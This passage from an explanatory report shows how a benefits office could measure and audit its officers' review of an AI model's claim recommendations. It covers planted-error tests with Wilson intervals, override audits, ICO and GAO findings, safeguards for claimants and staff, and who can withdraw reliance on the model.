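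To avoid the same problem, the benefits office could copy closed claims on which the model wrongly recommended refusal, change the names and dates, and add 20 a month to the officers' queue. Suppose that after three months the officers have caught 42 of 60, or 70 per cent. A suitable 95 per cent interval for a sample this small is the Wilson interval, where p is the share caught, n the number planted and z is 1.96:

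{p + z²/2n ± z√[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²]} / (1 + z²/n)

This gives roughly 57 to 80 per cent. Under the earlier figures, a £20 check of these refusals pays for itself if it catches more than about 55 per cent of errors. The test therefore narrowly supports keeping the check, because the true rate could be below 55 per cent if real errors are a little harder to find than the planted ones.

The office could not use the result to rank its two officers. If one caught 24 of 30 planted errors and the other caught 18 of 30, chance could easily explain the difference. The office should also be cautious about ending the test once the score looks good. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that people detect fewer threats when threats are rare, which is one reason airports add images of threats. Officers who review 44 wrong refusals a month, 20 of them planted, may be more alert than officers who review only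 the 24 real ones.

Who runs the test can affect the result. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) also sends people through checkpoints with hidden prohibited items. In its 2016 audit *Aviation Security*, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) explained that screeners who failed these tests had to retrain before returning to their duties. However, GAO reported that an independent contractor's tests indicated the TSA's own results had probably overstated screeners' performance. Some airports had also failed to report data on planted images, and GAO found that the TSA did not track whether local staff acted on national recommendations from its covert tests. Three years later, according to HSToday, the tests had improved, but a new process for fixing the weaknesses they exposed had not fully worked.

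### Auditing the overrides

Planted errors measure what officers miss. To find out whether officers' objections are sound, the office has to reopen claims on which they overrode the model. Suppose officers settled every dispute themselves before the office appointed an arbiter, and the validation unit now reopens a random sample of 100 overrides from that period and finds that 39 were right. The true share of correct overrides is probably between 29 and 49 per cent, by the simpler margin-of-error formula used earlier for the model's error rate.

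Most of the overrides were therefore probably wrong, but that alone does not justify banning them, because a wrongful refusal costs more than a wrongful payment. An officer who pays a claim against the model's advice saves the office £500 if she is right and costs it £200 if she is wrong, so such overrides are worthwhile when more than 29 per cent are right. When she refuses a claim that the model would approve, the amounts are reversed, so more than 71 per cent must be right. The unit should therefore separate the 100 overrides by whether the officer paid or refused the claim, and by type of claimant.

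| Override | Proved right | 95% interval | Share needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed: officer pays, model would refuse | 14 of 18 | 55–91% | 29% |
| Self-employed: officer refuses, model would approve | 9 of 15 | 36–80% | 71% |
| Not self-employed: officer pays, model would refuse | 10 of 30 | 19–51% | 29% |
| Not self-employed: officer refuses, model would approve | 6 of 37 | 8–31% | 71% |

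The audit justifies letting officers pay self-employed claimants whom the model would refuse, and ending officers' power to refuse other claimants whom the model would approve. In the middle two rows, the break-even share lies inside the interval, so the office has no firm basis for siding with the officer or the model. It can send those disputes to the arbiter and reopen more of them.

The result does not justify disciplining officers for the 61 wrong overrides. Half of the 48 decisions to pay against the model's advice were wrong, yet the overrides still saved £7,200 overall. The unit also cannot tell from the audit how many of the model's errors officers missed, because the sample contains only claims on which they disagreed with the model. A manager would need many more cases to judge an individual officer.

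### What recent audits measured

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, examined human review in practice by speaking to employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* puts the number of employers at more than 30. Most thought their recruitment tools only supported decisions, but the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concluded that employers were using the tools to make decisions without meaningful human involvement.

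In one case study, a manager was trained to review every candidate's score but concentrated on those the tool rated green and only glanced at those rated red before rejecting them. The ICO treated those rejections as solely automated, although a person had clicked the button. An employer could find this by comparing the time spent on red and green candidates, but an overall average might hide it. The ICO did not publish how many wrong scores the managers caught, so its findings are better evidence that reviews were missing than of how well people review when they try.

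Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* reports that the ICO's draft guidance requires meaningful human involvement in every decision that an organisation wants to keep outside the rules on automated decisions, so occasional spot checks are not enough. If the benefits office is in the UK, its 472 unread approvals would probably count as automated, even if it audits a sample well. It would then have to tell those claimants about the decision and let them obtain a human review. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), part of the same draft, recommends recording how the reviewer reached a conclusion and watching for frequent reversals, which may point to a fault in the system.

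Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) lists similar evidence that persuaded an Austrian court that decisions were not solely automated, including training in independent assessment, routine scrutiny of results, record keeping and moderation of decisions. These are signs of a working procedure, but an organisation could have them all and still not know what share of the AI's errors its reviewers catch.

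Researchers have begun to treat the success rate of human review as something to measure. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI in drug development, classes human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and failures need direct evaluation. *READY or Not* (2026) sets out READY, a method that requires an organisation to measure how often human review succeeds or state openly what it assumes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a READY comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human review differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its cases and the other 29.6 per cent. On 1,000 benefits claims, that difference would be 96 files, or about 67 hours' work at 42 minutes each.

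*Keeping an Eye on AI* contains a template for documenting who oversees what. The paper applies it to four uses of AI, including hiring, where it exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the work to the other. The paper does not measure how many errors overseers caught. For now, an organisation that wants that figure will mostly have to run its own test.

### Keeping the test from harming claimants or staff

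A planted error must never affect a real decision. The office should plant errors in copied or invented claims rather than live ones, because a claimant could lose money if the officer misses a deliberate mistake in their file. The test administrator should keep a list of the planted claims, and the software should block letters and payments for them. The validation unit must also exclude them from its error rates and from any data it sends to the developer, so that the model is not evaluated or trained on them.

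Officers should know that the office plants errors, but not which claims contain them. If they discover a secret test, they may start to assume every odd file is a test and stop reporting real problems. Announcing the practice may make them more careful, which is good as long as the testing continues.

Using the case records to monitor reviewers carries a different risk. In 2019 the ICO said that reviewers must be confident nobody will penalise them for overriding an AI system, and that monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree without showing that they assessed the output (Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) reproduces both points). An officer whose manager tracks how often she overrides and how often she agrees may feel she will be in trouble either way. Her safest response is to override about as often as her colleagues,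 whatever the files contain.

The office can reduce this pressure by limiting who sees each officer's results. Each officer could see her own, and the validation unit could use named records to study errors and arrange training. Her supervisor and the head of claims would receive only combined figures, unless there were evidence of carelessness or dishonesty. Because there are only two officers, the supervisor could often work out who did what, so the rule against using overrides in appraisals matters more than removing the names.

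### Who can withdraw a right to rely

The validation unit, which can already suspend the model, should also receive the full results of these tests and have the power to withdraw a right to rely on its outputs. The head of claims needs the findings too, because low catch rates may be due to short staffing. The internal auditor should also follow up on these findings, the step GAO found missing at the TSA.

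The unit should publish its threshold before the test. For refusals, it could allow officers to rely on a checked recommendation only while the whole interval for the catch rate is above the break-even point of 55 per cent. Officers would have to catch at least 41 of 60 planted errors. If they caught 35, the unit would withdraw the right, and officers would have to decide those claims from the file until a new test showed that more time, better information or training had fixed the problem. Training may not be enough, because a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, cited in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, found that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training alone does not prevent the resulting errors.

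A withdrawal can cover only part of the system. In the hospital example in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a governance committee limits an AI tool to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead can suspend it for the conditions on which it has failed. The benefits office could likewise withdraw the right for refusals but keep it for the monthly totals. It could also withdraw one officer's right, as airports do when a screener's score is too low. It should first test her on enough planted errors to rule out bad luck, and it should restore the right when she passes a new test.

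The power to withdraw a right is of little use if the office cannot cope afterwards. Deciding the 328 refusals from the file would take 42 minutes each instead of ten. This would add about 175 hours a month, more than one full-time officer works. The office's plan for borrowing trained staff if it loses the model should therefore also cover a withdrawal. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends practising a halt and timing it. The office could hide the recommendations on refusals for one day, count the claims left waiting at the end of it, and check whether anyone could still see the model's output.
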